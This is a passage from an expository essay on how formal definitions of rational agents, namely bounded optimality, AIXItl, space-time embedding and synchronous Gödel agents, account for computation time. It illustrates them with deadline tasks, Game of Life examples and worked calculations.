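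Suppose each of the first 100 steps has a weight of 0.01 and later steps have none, and that with probability one half a glider arrives from the surroundings and reaches the heart after 40 steps. A square that does nothing to protect its heart has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. A square that works out where to put a shield and finishes it in 30 steps has a value of 1. If the same work takes 50 steps, the shield comes too late and the value is 0.7. If the work takes 30 steps but its debris always destroys the heart after 20 steps, the value is only 0.2.

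Slowness and debris both lower the value, even though the equation contains no penalty for either. This happens because the agent's calculation consists of cells changing state under the same rules that move the glider.

### Four effects of computing

Computing takes time, uses energy and gives off heat. It also leaves data in a memory that others may read or alter, and it can damage the hardware it runs on. No physical agent can compute without taking time and using energy. Genewein and colleagues list both among the fundamental limits on artificial superintelligence, because the physical world runs in real time and, by Landauer's principle, erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. The table shows whether each effect can change an agent's score under the three definitions.

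| Effect of computing | Bounded optimality | AIXItl | Space-time embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy and heat | Only if added to the action | No | If ρ describes it |
| Memory open to others | Reading, if added to the action | No | If ρ describes it |
| Damage to the hardware | Total failure, if its cause is added to the action | No | If ρ describes it |

In the 1995 model, the next state of the environment is X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)). Neither the program nor its internal state I(t) appears in this formula. Two programs that emit the same actions at the same times therefore produce the same history and have the same value, even if one runs the processor at full power and the other leaves it almost idle. Delay changes the score only because the null actions a program emits while it computes count as actions.

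A designer can add some of the missing effects by redefining the action. For example, M could emit its power use along with a bin number, and f_e could then warm the room. M could also emit a copy of I(t) so that the environment could read the agent's memory. Effects in the other direction are harder to add. M calculates I(t+1) using only the program, I(t) and the percept, so nothing outside can overwrite the agent's memory. The environment can simulate a burnt-out processor by ignoring all later actions. But a processor that runs at half speed when hot changes how M works, and the model treats M as fixed. To include this effect, the designer would have to make M part of the state X(t), which amounts to accepting Orseau and Ring's proposal.

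In AIXItl, a candidate's true value depends on ξ(percepts, given actions), which contains no term for any of the four effects, not even delay.

ξ includes every computable environment. Because AIXItl is computable, these include environments in which a simulated copy of its computer heats up as it works, and they might predict the temperature correctly. But the agent can influence them only through its actions. Two candidates that take the same actions would therefore face the same temperature, however much each computed, so the heat can never be a reason to prefer the one that computes less.

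Under space-time embedding, all four effects can change the score because ρ gives the probability of the agent's next state, including its memory and anything else that a calculation may have altered. The size of the change depends on ρ. If ρ describes a world in which processors stay cold, heat will not count. Waste heat that endangers a patient in the next room also lowers the agent's value only if the utility function u includes the patient. Orseau and Ring allow for this by letting p_k stand for the whole environment from the third step on, although p_1 still has at most ℓ bits. They concede that people know far too little about ρ, which would have to describe the universe we live in.

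### Scoring computation and representing it

Taking computation seriously in a theory of agents could mean requiring that the agent's score reflect how its computing affects the world, or that the agent represent its own computing, for example by predicting how long a calculation will take. A definition can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Bounded optimality satisfies the first, at least for delay, and leaves the second open. In the three-rule example, the program that runs only r2 has no information about the clock, the deadline or itself. Its five seconds of computing still affect its score, and it is optimal because the designer took them into account. An even simpler case comes from the Game of Life, where a pattern of seven live cells called an eater can absorb a glider that hits it at the right angle and then return to its original shape. A heart with eaters in the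 right places might be the best possible p_1 in some surroundings, even though it represents nothing.

Orseau and Ring use this point to deal with self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment by computing, so an agent that calculates the consequences of its actions would also have to consider the consequences of that calculation. A theory of how agents should reason would need a rule for where this stops. Their definition instead assigns a value to every initial program and selects the one with the highest value. That program "may, or may not, deal with self reference", and does so only as far as is useful in its environment.

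Representing its own computation helps an agent when the effects of that computation vary in ways the designer could not account for in advance. If the mail sorter's processor overheats only on hot days, a program that checks its temperature and switches to a smaller network can do better than any fixed sequence of networks. Horvitz's medical system explicitly estimates the harm from delay for the same reason. In these cases, agents that represent their computation will score higher under a definition that scores computation, even if the definition does not require them to represent it.

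### Objections to space-time embedding

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau had already answered a similar complaint in the interview with MIRI. He agreed that the framework is general enough to describe a stone, which ignores its inputs and always produces the same output. He also argued that an artificial intelligence might copy itself and spread over many computers and robots, and nobody could then identify it as a single system with inputs and outputs.

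This is a good reason not to build a fixed boundary into the definition, but it doesn't make the definition useful. Russell and Subramanian make strong assumptions about deadlines and rules, and obtain a method for computing the best program. Hutter's algorithm is far too slow to use, but its steps are completely specified. Orseau and Ring prove that no agent can be best in every environment, but they don't construct the best agent for any environment, even a small grid with a single glider.

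The best agent exists, because only finitely many programs have at most ℓ bits. But if ρ is a universal mixture, no algorithm can calculate these values exactly. Orseau tells people who find the framework too difficult to blame the real world. This is partly fair, since a more convenient definition could be wrong about real computers. But a designer still has to choose a program, and the equation doesn't help with that choice.

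It is also unclear what the agent is after the first step. In the Game of Life, the cells of the original square immediately begin to interact with their neighbours, and the heart may drift out of the square. Orseau and Ring write that the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear" and that p_k can then be regarded as a window onto the part of the environment that u scores. They also describe the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the environment uses that tape like any other working memory.

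The blurring makes it harder to say whose intelligence the value measures, but the value can still be calculated, because u can score a region of the world whether or not anybody calls it an agent. According to Orseau and Ring, only the processes that write p_1, such as the programmers, make genuine choices, and the programmers are part of the environment. They say their framework lets people discuss what an agent is and what it means for one to die, but they do not answer these questions. They also admit that for systems with a narrow task the framework may be a step backward from Russell's definition, because it hides the loop of actions and percepts, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

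### Predicting one's own actions

Work by Wyeth and Hutter, published in 2025, keeps more of the ordinary framework. AIXI treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the world. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that uses a single universal distribution to predict its actions and percepts together. Each action the agent takes then counts as evidence, and hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight.

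Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment there is, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule, although a person would see it almost immediately. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to zero. These action sequences are incomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. They also prove that if the probabilities of the possible next symbols are rescaled to add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes.

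Neither result involves running time. The agent is incomputable, and its history consists of turns. Joint AIXI treats its actions as events in the world, but not the computation that produces them.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. If an agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions about both eventually match the true probabilities. This condition is hard to satisfy because a universe that contains such an agent is more complex than any computable one, so an agent that considers only computable universes leaves out its own.

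Meulemans and colleagues solve this by adding an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. Such an oracle could easily be inconsistent. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, and then output the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong, but the oracle can stay consistent by tossing a coin when the probability is exactly one half. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an oracle of the kind they need exists, and that approximate versions of their agents belong to universes the agents consider. Genewein and colleagues regard this as an answer to the problem that AIXI lies outside its own class of environments.

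These agents can reason about others like themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, an agent can take its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and so has a reason to cooperate. But an agent still faces no penalty for thinking longer. Each universe outputs its history one bit at a time. For each bit, it can query the oracle only a limited number of times, but it can do any amount of other computation. The history is the same whether a bit takes one step or a trillion. Computation time makes a difference only if a calculation never ends, because the history then stops.

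The theory of Meulemans and colleagues therefore meets the demand for representation but does not score the agent's computation. They also set aside cases in which the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy, although Orseau and Ring had made those cases central. The result concerns what is consistent in principle, since the agents are incomputable and must share the same oracle.

### Agents smaller than their world

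Running time appears in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025). The paper's environments can carry out any computation and, like the Game of Life, apply the same local rule everywhere. An agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of such an environment, with some cells for input, some for output and some for its internal state. The environment may need k steps to carry out one step of the agent.

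In the Game of Life, the state of a cell one step from now depends on the cell and its 8 neighbours. Two steps from now it depends on 24 surrounding cells, and ten steps from now on 440. The more environment steps an agent needs for each of its own, the more of its surroundings can interfere before it finishes. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells include every cell that can affect the internal state within k steps, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that receives percepts and emits actions. This gives the agent a precise boundary, which Orseau and Ring's agents lack. A glider that wrecks the agent's interior would count as an input. The agent's cells are fixed in advance, so the result does not cover a pattern that drifts across the grid.

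They also prove that every such agent has a finite capacity, set by the size of its internal state, and that there is therefore some behaviour it cannot produce. In the proof, they add that the k steps further limit what the agent can observe and do, because the environment changes faster than the agent can follow.

The agent's objective, however, does not include k. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a measure called interactivity:

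interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, either from nothing or from a record of the past. An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action, because its future is simple, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but depends on earlier experience. The measure is computed from the agent's own inputs and outputs, so slowness lowers the score only if it changes them.

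Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity rises with the agent's capacity, and that an agent which stops learning is suboptimal. Their argument for the lower bound uses an agent that searches through all possible futures up to some horizon before it chooses an output. They acknowledge that this search takes a lot of computation, and they deal with that by making the simulated part of the agent small enough. They do not work out how many steps the environment takes during the search, or what happens to the agent's inputs in that time.

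The experiment has no outside environment. A neural network chooses actions, observes only those actions, and is trained to act in ways that a separate predictor can learn to predict if it keeps learning, but that a frozen copy of the predictor could not. Deep networks of a standard nonlinear type soon failed at this, while deep linear networks continued to succeed and did better with more layers. The experiment compares how well different networks keep learning with limited capacity. It cannot measure how much an agent loses by thinking slowly, because nothing else happens while the network computes.

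## Whether the world waits: one deadline task under both definitions

Bounded optimality and AIXItl give different results even on the small task with three rules and an uncertain deadline. The rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, and the best program on the original machine is worth 0.25. Neither Russell and Subramanian nor Hutter applied AIXItl to this task, so this calculation is only an illustration. It favors AIXItl as much as possible by assuming that the preparation is complete, that every rule has a short enough proof, and that each rule's claimed value is exactly its quality.

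### One turn of AIXItl

If the world waits, nothing else happens between a letter's arrival and AIXItl's answer. AIXItl runs all three rules, compares their claims and follows r3, which earns it 0.7 on every letter.

On a shared clock, one processor needs 2 + 5 + 7 = 14 seconds to run the three rules, and the deadline always comes within 10 seconds. AIXItl therefore misses every deadline and earns nothing. It has a usable recommendation from r1 after 2 seconds, but it compares claims only when every candidate has finished or run out of time. Dividing the processor equally among the rules doesn't help, because they then finish at seconds 6, 12 and 14, and the comparison still waits for r3.

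AIXItl would normally have far more than three candidates. With ℓ = 20 there are up to 2^20, or about a million, and if each runs for 7 seconds, one turn takes about 85 days.

AIXItl does not score candidates on speed, so even a much faster rule would not help it. Suppose we add a rule r4 that matches r3 in quality but takes only one second. On a shared clock, r4 alone is worth 0.63, so it replaces r2 as the bounded-optimal program. In AIXItl, r4 ties with r3, and Hutter suggests breaking ties alphabetically, regardless of speed. Even if r4 wins the tie, AIXItl runs all the other rules before using r4's answer, so adding r4 lengthens the turn from 14 seconds to 15.

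A designer could change the algorithm to act on the highest claim so far when the deadline arrives. If it ran r1, r2 and r3 in that order, it would be worth 0.25, as much as the bounded-optimal program. If it started with r3, it would be worth 0.21. But with a million 7-second candidates, the algorithm would finish only one before the last possible deadline, so its success would depend on which program came first. Theorem 14 would no longer apply, because its proof relies on comparing every claim.

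### Worlds in which time costs nothing

The waiting world is a limiting case of Russell and Subramanian's model in which a null action leaves the environment unchanged (f_e(null, X) = X) and utility does not depend on how long the environment stays in one state. Two programs that take the same actions in the same order then have the same value, even if one needs a second per action and the other a century. The machine's memory still limits which programs can run, but its speed does not affect their value.

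Theorem 2, which covers a fixed penalty of c per second, leads to the same limit. The table compares the values of r3 alone, a program that runs all three rules, and a program that runs a million 7-second candidates, of which r3 is the best.

| Cost per second (c) | r3 alone | All three rules | A million candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | far below 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.56 | far below 0 |
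| 0.00000001 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When c is zero, all three programs are bounded-optimal. The program with a million candidates has positive value only if c is below about one ten-millionth per second, which means the world must barely change while the program computes.

Russell and Subramanian call a task environment real-time if the utility of an action depends on when the agent takes it. If timing didn't matter, calculative rationality would be as good as perfect rationality, and the exhaustive chess program that lost every tournament game on time would play perfect chess. Their link with complexity theory also requires timing to matter. If a correct answer kept its value however late it came, every program that always answers correctly would be optimal, and a slow sorting algorithm would be as good as a fast one.

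*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same limit by slowing the environment. In its model, the environment changes at fixed intervals and receives a null action if the agent isn't ready. If the interval is long enough, the agent always finishes in time, so the environment in effect waits.

They trained a language model with four billion parameters on versions of the games Frogger and Snake that waited for its moves, then tested it on versions that didn't. They measured the time between game updates in tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. In Frogger, the player guides a frog across lanes of moving traffic. On a version it had not practised, the model won 49% of games when the traffic moved every 400 tokens, 8% at 200 tokens and none at 50. It lost every one of the other games because the traffic hit the frog while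 the model was still reasoning, not because it chose a wrong move.

AIXItl fails the deadline task in the same way, by making a good choice too late. When Schneider and colleagues trained the same model at a gradually increasing pace and let it see new observations while it reasoned, it still won 69% of games at 50 tokens. So the model could play at that speed, but training in a world that waits had not taught it to. The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games.

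### What Hutter gains by stopping the clock

Hutter's theory is more general than bounded optimality because it separates learning from computing time. It counts turns instead of seconds, so it can define a best learner for all computable environments without specifying a machine, and the definition stays the same when hardware improves. Under bounded optimality, the best program can change with the machine.

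Many tasks also change little or not at all while the agent thinks. An open mathematical problem, for example, stays the same while a mathematician works on it. Schneider and colleagues note that training in environments that pause while the agent thinks works well for programming and most computer use, where little changes until the agent acts. A theory of such tasks can ignore thinking time with little loss, as long as someone is willing to wait for the answer.

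Hutter says he invented AIXItl because "in the real world computation time matters". But in his model, the length of a turn can't affect the environment. He gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good, before it has had time to learn to recharge. He concludes that the robot needs some built-in ability to look after itself. In his model, the battery can lose charge with every turn, but it can't lose more in a turn of 85 days than in a turn of one second.

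### Buying back the time with a faster machine

Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) compares a program running on a machine k times faster with its rivals running on the original machine. For fixed ℓ and t, AIXItl is slower than its candidates by a constant factor, so a fast enough machine makes up for it. Hutter similarly writes that if some program can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl can too, in the same time up to a very large constant factor.

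In the three-rule task, AIXItl on the faster machine finishes after 14/k seconds, so its value is

0.7 × (1 − 14/(10k))

This reaches 0.25 when k is about 2.2. With a million 7-second candidates, k has to be about 1.1 million. Slowing the world by the same factor would stretch the 10 seconds to about 132 days. Since k is a constant in both cases, AIXItl is ABO for this task.

That result holds only if AIXItl finishes its preparation before the first letter arrives and the good rules have proofs. If only r1 had a proof, AIXItl would follow r1 on every machine and earn at most 0.2, so no value of k would be enough.

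The same could happen even if every rule had a proof. A claim refers to a rule's average reward over all computable environments, whereas ABO depends on the rule's value in the environments the designer specified. If r1 could justify the highest claim, AIXItl would follow r1, although r3 sorts more letters correctly. With t fixed, a faster machine would not change the claims.

ABO also covers every program that the machine can run, while AIXItl matches only programs within ℓ and t. In the three-rule task, a t of 10 seconds is enough, because any slower rule always misses the deadline. But the worst-case definition of ABO allows increasingly complex environments, and if the best programs for them need more and more time, those programs eventually exceed any fixed t. Finally, a new program must be able to take over after each turn, as it can in the mail sorter.

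On a finite machine, ℓ has a maximum, which is about 67 million bits for the personal computer with eight megabytes of memory. To allow for all programs of that length, AIXItl would need a k with about 20 million digits, which is still a constant. Even ℓ = 166, enough for about 21 characters of text, would require a k of about 10^50, as large as the exhaustive chess program needs. AIXItl is therefore another program that only a limit on k would exclude.

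Schmidhuber (2003) makes a related objection in *Gödel Machines*, writing that constant factors typically far above 10^1000 slow AIXItl down and that Hutter's O() notation for its computation time hides them. Hutter's alternative has an even larger added constant and would not help here, because a calculation in the three-rule task is useful only if it finishes within 10 seconds.

The factor k that AIXItl needs grows with the number of candidate programs, whereas the universal program p_U needs a factor of four however many rules its designer chose from, provided that its components are the best for their deadlines. A definition that required the same k to suffice for machines with ever larger sets of programs would therefore exclude AIXItl but could still admit p_U. Designers would also not have to decide how large a k is too large.

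### Short turns and null actions

A designer could instead redefine the turn to always last one second, with AIXItl outputting a null action whenever it has nothing better. Hutter's protocol already allows the environment to produce a percept that doesn't depend on the agent's latest action, which is how he models simultaneous moves in games. With one-second turns, the universal mixture also includes environments in which several null actions in a row lead to a jam.

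A candidate's own delays then lower its expected reward. A program that uses r3 outputs null actions while r3 runs, and the deadline may come before r3 finishes. A faster program of the same quality has a higher expected reward, so it can justify a higher claim.

If AIXItl's own work took no time, each candidate could compute for a full second per turn and hold its recommendation until the deadline. AIXItl would then follow the best rule that had finished, and its average value would be 0.37, as high as that of an agent that knew every deadline in advance.

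In practice, the candidates must share the processor. With three candidates, each gets a third of a second per turn, so r1 finishes at second 6, and r2 and r3 would need 15 and 21 seconds. The value is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. With a million candidates, each gets about a microsecond per turn, and even r1 takes 24 days. Short turns therefore count each candidate's delay against it, but AIXItl's choice among them doesn't account for the total time spent running them. To keep up, it still needs a machine about as many times faster as there are candidates.

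*Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the general problem with fixed turns. Its agent has exactly one time step to choose each action. A slower agent has to split its calculation into stages that each fit into one step, while a faster agent has to wait for the next observation. The ideal step therefore lasts as long as the agent's calculation. For AIXItl with a million 7-second candidates, the step would last 85 days.

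Forcing an agent to answer within every step can also make its answers worse. Schneider and colleagues trained one version of their model to output a move before each update of the game. At 50 tokens per update, this version never lost a Frogger game by being late, but wrong moves ended 76% of its games.

### A clock among the percepts

Another possible repair is to include a clock reading in each percept. AIXItl could then learn that rewards stop after a certain time and choose actions that finish a task in fewer turns, such as accepting a draw in chess. It could not shorten a turn by computing less, because it runs every candidate regardless of the clock reading.

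A clock reading is more useful to an agent that can control how long it computes. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained such agents for five games. In fast versions of Hex and Go, the board stays fixed while a player plans, but that player's clock runs, and the agent sees how much time it has left. Before each move, a small network chooses how many simulations to run, from 2 to 128 in Hex, and each simulation uses one unit of clock time. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the game continues while the agent plans, and a fast policy chooses its actions in the meantime.

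In all five games, agents that varied their thinking time did better than agents with a fixed thinking time. Deciding how long to think also takes time, which could have led to the regress Thorstad describes. Muppidi and colleagues avoid most of this delay because the small network runs much faster than the search it controls. They don't prove that its decisions are the best possible.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine stores a clock reading in its memory, which its hardware updates at every step. Its utility function can take into account the resources used by all its computations, including the search for proofs. Schmidhuber imagines such a machine at 8 pm, with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8.30. It has no time to work out every detail of the best route, but it may still be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. AIXItl has no comparable way to stop deliberating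 early.

### Two finite machines on one clock

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers change the interaction protocol. They object that in Hutter's model the agent and the environment each stop while the other computes, so the agent cannot tell how long the environment took to produce a percept.

In this model, the agent and the environment are both Moore machines. A Moore machine has finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and one of its states is the starting state. One function determines the next state from the current state and the input, and another determines the output from the state. At every tick, both machines read an input, change state and produce an output, which becomes the other machine's input at the next tick. While the agent spends many ticks on a calculation, the environment keeps responding to the agent's previous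 or provisional output.

The environment also has to produce a percept at every tick, whereas some programs in AIXI's universal mixture compute forever without printing one. Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier work that outlines a computable version of Solomonoff's prediction method for agents and environments that share a clock.

Adaptation here means finding a better action for the same situation, and self-improvement means finding the same action more quickly. Under Hutter's protocol, only adaptation can increase an agent's reward, but self-improvement can too if the agent and environment share a clock. The agent and environment are still separate machines in the shared-clock model, so it can include delay without fully embedding the agent in its environment. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that full embedding is a useful theory of intelligence.

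Zimmermann and colleagues define an arena as a family of agents, a family of environments and a function S that scores every agent in every environment. The highest score that any agent in the family achieves in environment E is the pre-established score of E, and an agent's loss is the amount by which it falls short:

S_pre(E) = the maximum of S(A, E) over all agents A in the family

L(A, E) = S_pre(E) − S(A, E)

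A Gödel agent is one whose largest loss across all environments is as small as possible. If both families are finite, at least one Gödel agent exists. If both are infinite and the scores are bounded, there may be no Gödel agent, but for any positive margin, some agent's largest loss is within that margin of the greatest lower bound.

The three rules can serve as an example, with fixed deadlines of 4, 6 and 8 seconds as the environments. The scores, set in advance, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7.

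| Agent | Loss at 4 s | Loss at 6 s | Loss at 8 s | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| r2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| r3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| r1, r2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AIXItl with three candidates | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

r2 is the Gödel agent among these five, and AIXItl has the largest loss because it misses every deadline. The synchronous model therefore changes how AIXItl scores without making it faster. The Gödel agent criterion also differs from bounded optimality because it doesn't use probabilities. If the deadline almost always came at 8 seconds, r3 would be bounded-optimal, but r2 would still be the Gödel agent.

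Zimmermann and colleagues tested the model in a simulation with 500 random environments, each with 5 states, 4 inputs and 6 outputs. Each state had a random score between 0 and 10. For each agent size from 2 to 8 states, they generated 100,000 random agents, ran every agent in every environment for 100 steps and averaged the scores. The smallest maximum loss fell as agents got larger, but each extra state helped less, and all estimates lay between 5.4 and 6 points.

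They call the result preliminary, and random sampling is a weak way to find the best large agents. Only 65,536 Moore machines with 2 states fit these environments, but about 10^48 with 8 states do, so 100,000 samples cover almost none of the larger machines. The simulation varied the agents' number of states but not their speed, so it doesn't test the trade-off between better and quicker actions that the model is meant to capture.

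### Putting time into a measure of intelligence

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected rewards in all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that two agents that would take the same actions get the same score, even if one needs infinitely more computation and so would never act in practice.

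One way to account for time is to let agents compute for as long as they like and weight their performance by the resources they use. Schaul and colleagues reject this because "hyperactive" agents could exploit it by acting randomly at great speed. For example, if the score is quality divided by running time, all three rules get 0.1 per second. A program that guesses in a thousandth of a second with a quality of only 0.001 gets 1 per second, ten times as much.

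They prefer a fixed time budget. The agent starts in a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and decides when to move to the evaluation phase. The environment then resets, and the score is the average reward over completed episodes. Averaging prevents an agent from raising its score just by rushing through many episodes. An agent that never leaves the learning phase scores zero, as AIXItl would if the budget ran out during its 85-day first turn.

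Schaul and colleagues would also prefer the environment to keep running, with the agent passing until it has decided. How much an agent loses by being slow then depends on the environment. It loses little by thinking in a quiet game but a great deal in a fast one. They call an environment that keeps running asynchronous and one that pauses synchronous, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues use "synchronous" for machines that never pause.

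The measure also depends on the environment's computing time. An environment's complexity is the length of its program plus the logarithm of its running time. With base-2 logarithms, an environment that takes twice as long to compute has half the weight.

Any such measure needs a unit of time. Schaul and colleagues suggest counting processor instructions, so that the result doesn't depend on the hardware. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* counts tokens for the same reason. These units make it easy to compare programs, but real deadlines are measured in seconds. In the three-rule task, r3 executes the same number of instructions on every machine, but it loses to r2 on the original machine and beats r2 on a machine twice as fast. Muppidi and colleagues therefore also tested their agents in real time, running the game on one processor and the agent on another, and found that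 the agents performed well without retraining.

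## Who searches for the best program, and who pays

In the deadline task, the clock starts when a letter arrives. By then, somebody has already worked out which program the sorter should run, and this can be much harder than sorting.

Suppose a machine has to decode messages that all use one fixed RSA key, as in Hutter's example. One of the two primes is enough to decode every message quickly, because dividing the key's product by it gives the other. For a common key size, each prime is 1,024 bits long, which any computer can store. If early answers are worth more than late ones, the bounded-optimal program has a prime, or something equally useful, written into its code. The definition picks out this program but doesn't help anyone find it. Somebody would have to factor the product first, and the time that takes doesn't affect the program's expected utility.

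AIXItl's search also includes this program if ℓ is a little more than 1,024 bits. It would then run up to 10^308 candidates every turn, and its score would not reflect that computation either.

### What each search needs and costs

| | Bounded optimality | AIXItl |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must know | The machine, the utility function and the probability of each environment | The three limits ℓ, t and ℓ_P, and a system of formal logic |
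| What the search covers | All programs that run on the machine | All proofs of length ℓ_P, then all retained programs within ℓ and t |
| Who searches | The designer | The agent |
| When | Before the agent starts | Before the first turn and again in every turn |
| Cost | Depends on the designer's method | About ℓ_P² · 2^ℓ_P steps, then 2^ℓ · t per turn |
| Where the cost appears | Nowhere in the definition | In Theorem 14, but not in the claims or rewards |

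The definition of bounded optimality doesn't prescribe a search method. For fixed sequences of rules, dynamic programming finds the best program quickly. In other cases, the designer may have nothing better than trial and error. If the possible environments are few, run for a limited time and can be simulated, the designer could in principle test every program in every environment. For the personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, the number of programs to test would be 2 to the power of about 67 million.

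The designer's search doesn't lower the agent's score because it happens before the agent starts. If the agent searches on its own machine while its environment keeps changing, the search lowers its score like any other computation. Suppose the mail sorter searches for the best sequence of its 40 networks at a million steps a second and sorts no letters in the meantime. Dynamic programming needs at most 1.3 million steps. The best sequence scores about 7% higher than the best single network, so the sorter makes up for the lost letters about 20 seconds after it starts. Checking all 2^40 sequences, at one step each, would take almost 13 days, and the sorter would catch up about 195 days after it starts. If a designer does the search in advance, both methods produce the same program with the same score.

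Space-time embedding also leaves out the designer's search, because its value function begins with the first program, p_1, which the programmers have already written.

### Expected problems and intractable designs

Das's doubts about bounded optimality rest on two questions. The first is which problems a designer should expect. In the three-rule example, r2 is optimal if the deadline is equally likely at any moment within 10 seconds. A designer who expects this and applies the definition correctly will choose r2, but if every deadline in fact comes at 4 seconds, r2 earns nothing, while r1 would earn 0.2.

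Knowledge of the environment can also make a program look cleverer than it is. Das discusses a simulated contest in which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found that a simple rule of thumb did as well as more sophisticated statistical methods, or better. Das infers that the rule must either be a better method of inference or have better prior information about that environment built into it. If the information explains the result, somebody had to acquire it, and the contest didn't count that work.

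The other question is how to find the best program once the expected problems are known. Das considers this intractable in any reasonably complex case, especially when the agent has to learn. One of the simplest learning problems is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one arm of a slot machine without knowing how well each arm pays. It has to balance trying new arms against pulling the one that has paid best so far. In 1974, John Gittins and D. M. Jones published an optimal method, which calculates a number for each arm from that arm's record and pulls the arm with the highest number. According to Das, people hailed it as almost miraculous. The method works only if each arm's chances stay the same and the value of a reward falls by a constant factor with each round of delay. If the chances change over time, or an opponent sets the payments, it is hard even to define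 the best way to play.

Das concludes that bounded optimality has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer" without removing it. He still thinks the shift makes sense, because a designer has to solve the problem only once, whereas an agent that optimised its own deliberation would have to solve a similar problem before every decision.

### How far the replies go

Russell and Subramanian wanted a worthwhile property that designers could prove their systems have. They claimed that bounded optimality is desirable, that people can construct provably bounded-optimal agents, and that artificial intelligence can usefully be defined as the study of bounded optimality. They expected little controversy about the first claim and conceded that the third might not last. Their proofs support the second claim only for simple machines. Russell later recommended starting with restricted machines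 and environments.

In a 1997 essay, which he revised in 2016, Russell still argued that bounded optimality is closer than perfect rationality to what people informally mean by intelligence. The revision draws on newer research, some of which he did with Nick Hay, into how agents can choose which computations to run. This research can make the design problem easier, but it doesn't provide a general way to solve it.

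Under asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO), the designer can build the universal program p_U without knowing the probabilities of the deadlines, and only has to find components that are optimal up to a constant factor. But ABO doesn't help with the RSA machine, where a program that searches for the prime is ABO only if the factor k is roughly as large as the number of steps in the search.

A learning algorithm can also do part of the designer's work. Under Theorem 7, the learned program's value approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows.

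Das explains why convergence alone is not enough. Researchers studying how agents learn to act have mostly asked whether an algorithm eventually finds the best way to behave, and much less often how much utility the agent earns before then. An agent in the world has no offline model to practise on, so its mistakes reduce its utility from the start. The learning in Theorem 7 takes place beforehand, so the theorem resolves the objection for designers who have enough past examples, but not for an agent that must learn while it acts.

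People have no designer to choose their methods in advance. *Humans* (Griffiths, 2019) describes a theory called resource rationality, under which a rational person uses the method that best balances expected utility against the computation it requires. For example, someone deciding whether to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers might sample possible outcomes by imagining them. Griffiths says that if they imagine each outcome as often as it would really happen, they need about 51 samples to be almost certain of refusing. Sampling each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the absolute value of its utility is more efficient. If death has a utility of −1,000 and survival a utility of 1, about 99.5% of these samples will be of death, so one is usually enough.

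Griffiths suggests that memory could supply such samples by storing or retrieving extreme events more readily. This would make people overestimate the probability of shark attacks, but also let them decide quickly. The suggestion doesn't explain how people come to have good methods. Griffiths distinguishes choosing among known algorithms from discovering new ones, and proposes treating both as a series of decisions about which computation to perform next. The theory counts only the computation used to run a method, so discovering the method needs a separate account.

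Das gives up the demand for proof. Even when nobody knows the best program, a designer can compare programs on the same machine and the same problems. Das recommends making those problems as realistic as possible and using the best program known. He says that if people would trust an agent to trade their stocks, manage their bank accounts and pay their mortgage, economists should also use it as their model of a trader. This approach seems the most workable of the replies, but which program is the best known depends on how hard people have searched, and the definition doesn't count that effort.

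### Moving the problem into an exhaustive search

AIXItl faces a similar objection. Much of the difficulty of artificial intelligence lies in finding a good program without trying them all. If AIXItl relies on an exhaustive search to find its program, it may have moved this difficulty into the search instead of solving it.

Hutter raised this objection himself. He replied that reducing artificial intelligence to a computational problem is still a real result. The other general systems he knew of either made stronger assumptions about the environment or had not clearly been shown to be optimal in every environment. He added that a formal theory can be a great step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute its answers.

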